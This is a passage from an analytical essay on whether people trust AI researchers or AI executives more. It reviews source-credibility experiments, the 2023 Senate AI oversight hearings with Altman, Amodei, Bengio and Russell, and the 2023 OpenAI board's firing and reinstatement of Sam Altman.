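A listener can therefore believe that a speaker knows the truth and would not lie outright, but still doubt that the speaker cares what happens to other people. Judgments of integrity and benevolence do tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.71 in the larger sample, compared with 0.52 between expertise and benevolence.

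In a third study, 137 people read a blog post about neurology and then rated six possible authors. These are the average ratings for four of them, with higher numbers more favorable:

| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally recognized professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Medical student in his third semester | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Neurologist who wants research to help patients and society | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |
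| Neurologist accused of releasing his company's drug without proper safety research, for profit | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |

The neurologist accused of putting profit first scored four points lower on benevolence than the one who wanted to help patients, a very large difference on a scale that spans six points. He also scored more than a point lower on expertise, although both were university research neurologists. Doubts about competence had less effect on the other ratings. The student scored 2.6 points lower than the professor on expertise but only about half a point lower on integrity and benevolence.

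However, Hendriks and colleagues described serious misconduct, and an ordinary job at a company would presumably harm people's view of a scientist much less. Their participants were mostly young, female and well educated. Still, the pattern resembles Walter and colleagues' finding that Americans rate AI scientists higher for competence than for trustworthiness. An AI company that responds to public distrust by citing its researchers' credentials is probably defending their competence, which is the quality people doubt least.

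### Scientists with industry ties

Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, tested how a scientist's employer affects people's judgment when no one has accused the scientist of anything. In March 2020 they asked 1,005 US adults to make five choices, each between two invented scientists for a local advisory board. The scientists' sex, ethnicity, field and workplace varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each trait separately. Working at a university instead of for the government raised a scientist's chance of selection by 9 percentage points. Field had a larger effect, with natural and medical scientists 16 to 31 points more likely to be chosen than economists.

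Participants also rated each scientist's qualifications and concern for the public's best interests. Industry scientists scored lower than government scientists on concern for the public. The preference for university scientists came from Democrats, while Republicans preferred industry scientists. A Democrat and a Republican on the same Senate committee might therefore react quite differently to a researcher from an AI company. Workplace mattered less to participants who could see the scientists' political party.

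Experiments on research funding mostly find a similar penalty. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley and colleagues, 2017) summarizes earlier studies in which disclosing industry funding lowered people's ratings of the research and their trust in the researchers. Trust fell further as the sums grew. But patients were not much less willing to join clinical trials run by researchers with such conflicts of interest, so a lower rating does not always change what people do. In their own three experiments, Besley and colleagues randomly varied which organizations took part in a health study. Michigan State University's *Public skeptical of research if tied to a company* (2017) reports that many people distrusted the findings if a company was involved, even one with a good reputation.

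Attacking a scientist's motives can damage their credibility more than attacking their ability. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, alleging a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to a scientist's claim, but calling the scientist's work sloppy or criticizing their education did not. Pointing out that a company researcher owns shares in the company is therefore a powerful reply to her claims, whether or not the shares have influenced her. However, the same paper discusses another study in which the quality of a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did.

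Professionals are also suspicious of good news. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial, Dutch psychiatrists rated an invented clinical trial 0.81 points less credible when its result was positive than when it was negative (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 1.18). Most of them believed that drug companies can influence results. But this difference did not depend on their attitude to industry funding, so they may have learned to distrust positive results from any trial.

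Safeguards against bias may do little to make research seem fairer, as the title of a 2019 paper by Besley, Zahry and colleagues indicates, *Conflict of interest mitigation procedures may have little influence*. The researchers asked people about a planned study of the health risks of trans fats. In the first of two experiments, 1,263 participants read about partnerships that combined a company, a university and a nongovernmental organization in different ways, with one of three procedures for limiting conflicts of interest. The researchers measured whether participants expected the scientists to listen to a range of views and minimize bias.

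### Experiments on AI

Psychologists and economists have only recently begun to run such experiments on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published online in *Science Communication* on February 24, 2026, reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Messages about scientific agreement on AI that benefits society led people to think that scientists agreed more. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favorable beliefs and more hope, and people with those beliefs and that hope tended to be more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness of it.

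The messages thus affected support indirectly. The evidence for each later step is weaker than for the first, because researchers can randomly assign people to read a message but not to feel hope. The messages also worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together well, and more through hope among people who were confident that they could.

Consensus messages about AI's dangers would be harder to write, because AI researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* also concerns scientists as a group, so it doesn't show how people respond to one scientist, let alone one who disagrees with an executive.

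*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closer to that question by varying both the message and the source it cited. The preregistered experiment had 2,142 US participants. A control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could sharply reduce energy use and carbon emissions from buildings, and two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one group's text cited scientific work and the other's cited a news article.

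Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group averaged 8.5. These are the changes relative to that group:

| Message | From a scientist | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message made a large difference, while the messenger made almost none. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI features, and with so many outcomes, a single difference could easily be due to chance. The harmful message also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a 200-point scale.

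This is consistent with Hovland and Weiss, because the messengers here were so similar. The texts differed only in the link they gave and in a few phrases, such as "a recent scientific study" or "a recent news article", and the news articles were reporting scientists' findings. Neither messenger had anything obvious to gain if readers believed the message. In Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, the share of students who trusted Oppenheimer was 92 percentage points higher than the share who trusted Pravda. The gap between an AI executive and a university researcher would probably fall between these extremes, since their interests visibly differ but they are not as far apart as a national hero and an enemy newspaper.

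Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attributes the same warning about AI to a researcher for some participants and to an executive for others. Recent work on alarming messages has varied other things. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading a packet of articles. The packets differed in whether they described AI systems in human terms, and another packet, called "Doomsday", emphasized severe risks to society.

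Without a direct test, nobody can say with confidence that the public believes a researcher's warning more than an executive's. The surveys show that people trust researchers more, but the mayoral experiment suggests that an executive's warning could be more persuasive because it may be more surprising. A useful experiment would include reassurances as well as warnings, because most people expect executives to be reassuring. It would also present company researchers and outside researchers as separate speakers. Participants would say beforehand what they expected to hear from each speaker, and answer questions again a month later.

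### Being believed and being reliable

All these experiments measure how much people believe a speaker, which may have little to do with how often the speaker is right. Hovland and Weiss's students moved toward Oppenheimer's supposed position on atomic submarines, though he argued in some booklets that they were practicable and in others that they were not, and he could not have been right in both. Giving weight to a physicist's name was still sensible, but the name was useful only if he had really examined the question and reached the conclusion attributed to him.

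Whether people believe a speaker depends partly on things unrelated to the speaker's reliability, such as whether they already agree and what politics they read into a warning. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018), 808 US adults were shown an opinion article by an invented scientist about the dangers of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather. He proposed no policies, but the subject alone sometimes changed how people saw his politics and his credibility. Views of AI scientists differ little by party so far, so warning about AI may not yet do much damage to a scientist's credibility with either side.

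Sincerity is relevant to reliability but doesn't guarantee it. Participants recognized this when they judged the mayoral candidate honest but doubted his facts. A researcher who has worked for years among colleagues worried about AI may sincerely overestimate the danger, and an executive surrounded by enthusiasts may sincerely underestimate it. A surprising admission is better evidence of reliability, but it will persuade listeners more than it should if they haven't noticed that the speaker gains from it.

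A speaker's stake in the outcome is also a poor reason to ignore them altogether. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars using estimates from sources who differed in how much they knew about cars and in whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend will probably name too high a price, but the buyer can allow for that and may still learn more from the mechanic than from a neutral person who knows nothing about cars. It makes sense to allow for the interests of company researchers and executives in the same way, because they have inside knowledge.

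Companies can also become more reliable without people believing them more. An AI company that lets outsiders publish test results without needing its approval has less room to make false claims about safety. But if people respond as they may have in the trans fat experiments, many will trust the company no more than before.

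## The US Senate in 2023: executives and scientists give similar warnings

Senate hearings in 2023 came close to the missing experiment, because researchers and executives gave similar warnings about AI to the same audience. Between May and July, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and three professors testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI could do great harm. The transcripts show what senators asked each of them and how much they seemed to believe.

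### From Hinton's resignation to the closed forums

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, left Google in late April 2023. He had worked there part-time for a decade, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, and said he left to speak freely about AI's risks, not to criticize the company. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* lists him as a vice president and engineering fellow. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he warned AI could create convincing hoaxes and said scientists should make sure they could control it before expanding it further.

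Hinton's resignation was some evidence that he meant his warnings, because he gave up a job, but he was 75 and the job was part-time. It added more to his credibility by removing a vested interest, since he no longer had an employer that his warnings could embarrass.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on May 16. CNN (2023) described him as the face of the new AI products, perhaps more than anyone else. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, testified alongside him.

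Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, and so did Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no law, so signing it did not commit a company to any action. Because scientists and executives signed together, it is impossible to tell from the public reaction whose names persuaded people.

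Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on July 25. The witnesses at its third hearing, on September 12, were Microsoft's president, Nvidia's chief scientist and a law professor (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). The next day Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the press and the public. Guests at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft, along with union leaders, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, stayed away because he objected to the largest technology companies advising Congress in private.

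### How senators treated Altman

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing, and most were friendly to Altman. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quotes Richard Durbin as saying he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. Cory Booker called Altman "Sam" and said he found Altman's values compelling, based on their earlier conversations. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, had also met Altman privately. Blumenthal said other industries claim to favor rules and then oppose every particular rule, but he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness here.

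The senators' reaction fits the experiments on unexpected messages. They expected a chief executive to resist regulation, so when Altman asked for it, they took that as a sign that he meant what he said. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) also noted the contrast with earlier technology leaders.

John Kennedy was the only senator to ask about Altman's personal finances. He asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he earned enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, then stopped asking questions. Altman's answer was incomplete, because OpenAI's website said he had a small indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. No one asked about his other investments, or about what he might gain besides money,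 such as influence over the rules. Booker did ask whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising, and Altman would not rule it out.

Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, a question no senator asked Marcus. Altman answered, "I love my current job," to laughter, and offered to recommend other people.

Some of the questioning was harder. Marsha Blackburn pressed Altman on paying musicians whose songs OpenAI might use for training. Amy Klobuchar described how ChatGPT had invented the address of a polling place. Hawley doubted that a new agency would work, because agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. The roughest exchange was with Montgomery. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency, and Lindsey Graham said he couldn't understand how she could hold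 that view. He had been easier on Altman, who had just agreed with him that AI tools should require a license.

Marcus both hurt and helped Altman's credibility. He told the senators that the companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us" and that the money at stake was a reason not to. He also caught Altman being evasive. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman then talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Only then did Altman say he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Yet Marcus later vouched for him, saying that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him in a way that television did not convey.

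### How they treated the scientists

Only five senators attended in July, although Blumenthal said many of his colleagues were traveling that day. In the committee's record, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he calls all three witnesses "true experts" and describes their views of the dangers as objective and based on facts. He made no distinction between Amodei, who ran a company, and the two professors. Amodei's reputation may have helped, since Axios (2023) had introduced him that morning as the head of a company known for releasing its technology slowly and carefully.

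Hawley did treat the executive differently from the scientists. He began by asking Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei couldn't remember exactly but guessed a low double-digit percentage. Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 percent, and asked why nobody had announced the deal at the time and whether Google would build Anthropic's model into its search engine. Nobody asked Bengio or Russell who paid for their research. In May, nobody had asked Marcus whether he still had a stake in any AI company, though he had founded some.

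Bengio raised the subject of independence himself. He said academics are a good though imperfect yardstick because many have no commercial ties and they need to protect their reputations to continue their careers. The argument is reasonable, but it describes academics in general, and a senator could have asked how well it applied to the two at the hearing.

Senators asked executives and scientists alike for advice. Kennedy asked the May witnesses what they would do as king or queen for a day, and Hawley asked the July witnesses what Congress should do at once. These were their main answers:

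| Witness | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | An agency to license the most capable models, safety tests, independent audits |
| Montgomery (IBM) | Rules for the riskiest uses, disclosure of training data, impact assessments |
| Marcus | Safety review before wide release, an agency that can recall products, more safety research |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Testing and auditing, by a new agency or existing ones |
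| Bengio | An agency, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable |
| Russell | An agency, and removal from the market of systems that behave unacceptably |

The lists overlap considerably, but the professors were more willing to impose costs on companies. Russell said that a recall could put a company out of business, and saw this as an advantage because companies would try harder to understand their systems. Bengio wanted nonprofit organizations to develop defenses against AI that escapes human control, so that the work would not compete with making money. Amodei put securing the supply of AI chips first in his opening statement. Doing so might protect national security and would also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors.

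Amodei could report test results that the professors did not have. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Based on those tests, he said that current models could fill in some of the steps that require specialized knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He also forecast that models might fill in all of them within two to three years. The senators had to take his word for both claims, but he was clearly the best-informed witness on the first.

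### A sincere warning or a bid for protection

The obvious argument for the executives' sincerity is that their warnings could hurt their companies. Customers may avoid a product that its maker calls dangerous, and a licensing agency could stop the maker from selling it. Altman also voiced his fear several months before OpenAI launched, in the February 2015 blog post that Blumenthal quoted. Scientists with no AI product to sell were giving much the same warnings.

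A competing interpretation is that executives wanted rules that smaller companies couldn't afford to follow. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls this "raising their rivals' costs." It also uses the term "Baptists," from an old theory about bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. If support for AI rules works the same way, the scientists' sincerity is weak evidence about the companies' motives, because self-interested companies would also benefit from having sincere allies.

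Altman's testimony contains evidence for both interpretations. He told Jon Ossoff that licensing should apply only to models above a certain level of capability, so that startups, open-source developers and independent researchers could continue their work. He told Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. A company that only wanted to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to propose that. But he also told Booker that having few companies at the frontier had some benefit, since the government would have fewer to watch. A threshold would also exempt a startup only while its models stayed below it. To catch up with OpenAI, the startup would need a license that OpenAI would already have. Marcus warned at the same hearing that badly designed rules could leave only the big companies able to compete.

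The industry's history makes it somewhat less likely that the executives were acting out of self-interest. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. They have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

Hawley also asked about a pause, which would have demanded more of companies than signing a statement. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Marcus had signed it, though he told Hawley that he mainly wanted to stop companies from releasing systems to something like 100 million people without outside review. Altman rejected the pause, saying that safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay, even though he said OpenAI was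 not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months.

### Scientists who rejected the talk of extinction

Some AI scientists thought the executives and the professors were both warning about the wrong danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He argued that the language models of 2023 could not plan or understand the physical world, and that a machine could be intelligent without having a drive to dominate anyone.

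Other critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, feared that speculation about extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that were already happening. The two had co-written a paper on the harms of ever-larger models, including bias and heavy energy use. Bender also argues that a language model predicts text from patterns in its training data and understands nothing, as Leach (2026) explains in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. On this view, even frightening talk of machines with general intelligence makes the companies' products sound more impressive.

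The distraction argument does not describe the two hearings well. Most of the May hearing dealt with current risks, as Altman remarked near the end. Senators asked about elections, jobs, privacy, music and local news. In July Hawley read out what Kenyan workers had been paid to screen descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. The critics' concern may apply better to press coverage or to the extinction statement, which mentioned no present harm.

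These scientists had interests too, and LeCun's were the most obvious. His employer, Meta, released its models for anyone to download, and licensing could have made that difficult. In July Bengio and Amodei both warned the subcommittee about open release of the most powerful future models. That autumn LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to shut down open AI research. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, question how sincere such accusations are when they serve the accuser's interests, and list LeCun's comments among their examples. Having an interest does not make LeCun's technical argument or Altman's warning wrong. Bender and Gebru worked outside the companies, so money is a poor explanation for their views.

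### What the companies asked for later

In May 2023, Altman's first recommendation to Kennedy was an agency with the power to license powerful AI models, but OpenAI later stopped asking for licenses. In March 2025, it urged the Trump administration to shield AI companies from the growing number of state AI laws. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring the government's approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. A company would be expected to keep asking for licenses whether it wanted protection from smaller rivals or feared its own technology.

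OpenAI had already argued to European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model should not in itself count as high-risk. Wei and colleagues write that industry groups fought the parts of the European Union's AI Act that covered general-purpose models. The experts they interviewed described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest rules.

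OpenAI's record fits a third explanation better than the first two. The company supported regulation in general while no bill was close to passing, but opposed particular rules that might bind it. Blumenthal had described this behavior in other industries and thought he did not see it in the AI industry. But Altman may have changed his mind. He had told Welch in 2023 that slowing American companies could let China move ahead, and Chinese competition grew stronger afterward. He also joined calls for slower development in 2026. Either way, his testimony was better evidence that he thought AI was dangerous than that his company would support a law about it.

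Anthropic was more consistent. It opposed a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, backed California's SB 53, and was still advocating mandatory independent testing in 2026. SB 53's most extensive requirements apply only to large companies, so the law burdened Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. Anthropic's support for it is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep those rivals out, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value.

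### Whom policymakers hear

Leach analyzed all six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry." The first three hearings were more balanced, with five witnesses from companies and four academics, and the last of the six featured former insiders. Leach's larger concern, which a count of witnesses can't address, is that industry witnesses shaped how everyone discussed the problem and made some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even un-American.

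Companies have a much larger advantage outside the hearing rooms. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. By 2025 each was spending about $3 million. Meta spent far more, over $24 million in 2024, though that covers lobbying on all subjects.

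Governments also need the companies' knowledge. Von Knebel writes in a policy brief for the research institute Mila that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more, and that most public-sector professionals see a lack of skills as an obstacle to using AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, mainly dominant companies with interests of their own.

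Wei and colleagues studied how this influence works through 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most were with academics and think tank staff, and the others included one current and one former congressional staffer. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only when it led to a policy that harmed the public interest.

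In 15 of the interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers toward some problems and away from others. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and academic capture in ten. In academic capture, companies influence policy through the academics and think tanks that policymakers consult. That is a good reason to ask professors about their funding too. In seven, the experts mentioned status, meaning that policymakers may give weight to industry figures because they admire them. Booker's and Kennedy's exchanges with Altman might be examples, although politeness at a public hearing is weak evidence of admiration.

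Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas critics in 2023 usually accused Altman of wanting rules so burdensome that only large companies could comply with them. OpenAI's later lobbying suggests that weak or absent rules were the more likely danger. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab propose borrowing remedies from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, such as binding rules for contacts between government and companies.

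### Whom policymakers trust

Witness lists and lobbying figures show who gets access to policymakers, but access is a poor measure of trust. A senator may call a chief executive to testify because the company has the information, or to make the executive answer under oath. Hawley, for example, questioned Amodei at length but plainly did not trust the companies behind him.

Senators' public statements suggest that they trusted executives for some purposes and not for others. Blumenthal believed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the dangers. But he warned that company scientists would "run circles" around an agency without enough money and expertise, and said in July that the government could not rely on private companies to police themselves. He seems to have trusted executives to inform him about AI but not to act responsibly without supervision, the same distinction that helps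 explain the opinion polls.

The testimony contributed to at least one bill. In May, Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. By July, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies that protection, and Blumenthal said it was based on what witnesses had told them. Altman's statement was especially useful because it went against OpenAI's interest and made it harder for the company to object later. The senators did not have to rely on executives alone, since Marcus had agreed that excluding AI from Section 230 would be an important start.

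No published survey appears to have measured whether legislators in the United States or Britain believe AI researchers more than AI executives. Such a survey would have to be confidential, because a senator who wants companies to cooperate has reasons to praise their chief executives in public. It should also cover different kinds of claims separately, because a senator could sensibly trust Amodei more on what Anthropic's tests had found and Russell more on whether those tests were good enough.

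## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman and the staff take his side, November 2023

Six months after Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI's directors fired him as chief executive, saying he had not been open enough with them. The accusation concerned his conduct, and it did not divide researchers from executives. The company's chief scientist voted to remove him, and then nearly all the staff demanded that he return.

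### From the firing to the return

The board announced on Friday, November 17, 2023, that it was removing Altman as chief executive. According to its statement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example of anything he had misstated or left out. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

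The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four decided to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the three outside directors held no shares in the company.

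The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that day. Three others left too, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. By early Monday about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The number reached 700 by the afternoon, according to VentureBeat, and 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Since only 23 employees had not signed, most of the company's researchers must have.

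Sutskever signed as well, three days after voting to remove Altman, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. Bret Taylor became chair of a new board that included Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman later wrote to the staff that "we didn't lose a single employee" and that he bore Sutskever no ill will.

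### What an outsider could know that week

On the day Altman returned, Fortune (2023) wrote, "We still don't know why Altman was fired." Anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that he and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn AI into products, and many people thought the firing came from a dispute about safety. Toner denied this a few weeks later, saying the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (Fortune, 2023).

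An outsider therefore had a vague accusation from four directors and a nearly unanimous reply from the staff that did not contradict it. The directors said that Altman had not been candid with them. The 747 employees wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they fired him and were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", and complained that they had seen no evidence of wrongdoing. Someone could agree with all of that and still think Altman had misled the board.

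The staff were also less able than the directors to judge whether Altman had been candid with the board, because engineers who train models usually don't hear what a chief executive tells directors. The staff did know how he treated them and whether the company could manage without him, which was relevant to whether he should run it.

The staff's letter should have done little to change an outsider's mind about whether Altman had misled the board. Most of the staff could not tell whether he had, and they had other reasons to want him back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thought there was a 50 percent chance he had misled the board, and that the staff were 90 percent likely to produce such a letter if he had been candid and 70 percent likely if he had not. By Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate should then fall only to 44 percent. The letter could have been strong evidence of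 his candor only if the staff would have been much less willing to sign it if he had misled the board.

The directors' silence was also a reason to doubt them, because people with good evidence usually produce some of it when their company is collapsing. But the directors might have had legal reasons for saying little, or a source to protect.

### What the staff stood to gain

Employees were about to sell some of their shares to a group of investors led by Thrive Capital, at an agreed price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, The Information reported, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to drop. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. After his return, Heeter and Clark put the size of the sale at up to $1 billion, and possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue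 After Altman Returns*. Anyone hoping to sell had a good reason to want Altman back, whether or not he had been honest with the board.

Microsoft's job offer also meant that employees risked fairly little by threatening to resign, and the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Those who signed had only threatened to leave. The directors were prepared to find out whether they would, but gave way before anyone had to.

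Still, many of the signers probably meant what they wrote. Brockman, Pachocki and two others left on Friday, before Microsoft had promised anyone a job, though people with their records could expect offers. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) reported that some signers held work visas they might have lost by quitting. A mass departure would also have reduced the value of the employees' shares. And the signers' complaint about the board's methods was reasonable given what they knew, since the directors had changed chief executives twice in three days without explaining why.

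Pressure may better explain some of the signatures. Staff pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' sources. An employee who opened the letter on Monday afternoon and saw 700 colleagues' names would have needed some courage to refuse, so these late signatures add little independent evidence.

### The law firm's review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, along with a statement that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

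The law firm WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman. The directors had acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The lawyers also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They concluded that the board had the authority to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

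OpenAI presented the review as support for its leaders, and Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that they were the right ones. But the published findings do not settle whether the original accusation was true. The directors could have described their reasons accurately and still been mistaken about Altman. A chief executive can also mislead a board in ways that permit it to dismiss him but do not require it to. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had published only a summary, so outsiders could not see which statements the lawyers had examined. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to hope the review would end the matter.

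### Sutskever's memo

More detail emerged through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed against Altman and OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever, who had left the company that May, testified under oath in the case on October 1, 2025, and excerpts appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said that before the firing he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo at their request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He did not send Altman the memo because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

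The directors did have evidence, but much of it was secondhand. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The board may have stayed silent partly because publishing them would have exposed Murati, whom it had just put in charge. The directors got an unflattering claim about how Altman left an earlier job from Sutskever, who got it from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to several other people named in the memo either, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Hardwig's chains of authority work only if someone at the end has the evidence, and nobody had checked whether Lightcap did.

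Sutskever said in the deposition that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, but he did not take back his view of Altman.

Sutskever's motives were mixed. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that his shares were worth $4 billion at the time of the firing. An accusation that endangers $4 billion looks like an extremely costly signal. However, Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, so he may not have seen the danger to the company. He also had complaints of his own. In one episode in the memo, Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) shows that two days after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology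 officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, until the board no longer had a majority obviously friendly to Altman.

That history could reflect a personal feud or an honest, long-held judgment that Altman could not be trusted. His later change of sides is easier to interpret. In November 2023 he seemed to have withdrawn the accusation, but at the trial in May 2026 he explained, according to CTech, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." His shares would have lost value too, though he denied having worried about them.

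### Testimony at the 2026 trial

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The board crisis was a side issue in the case, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

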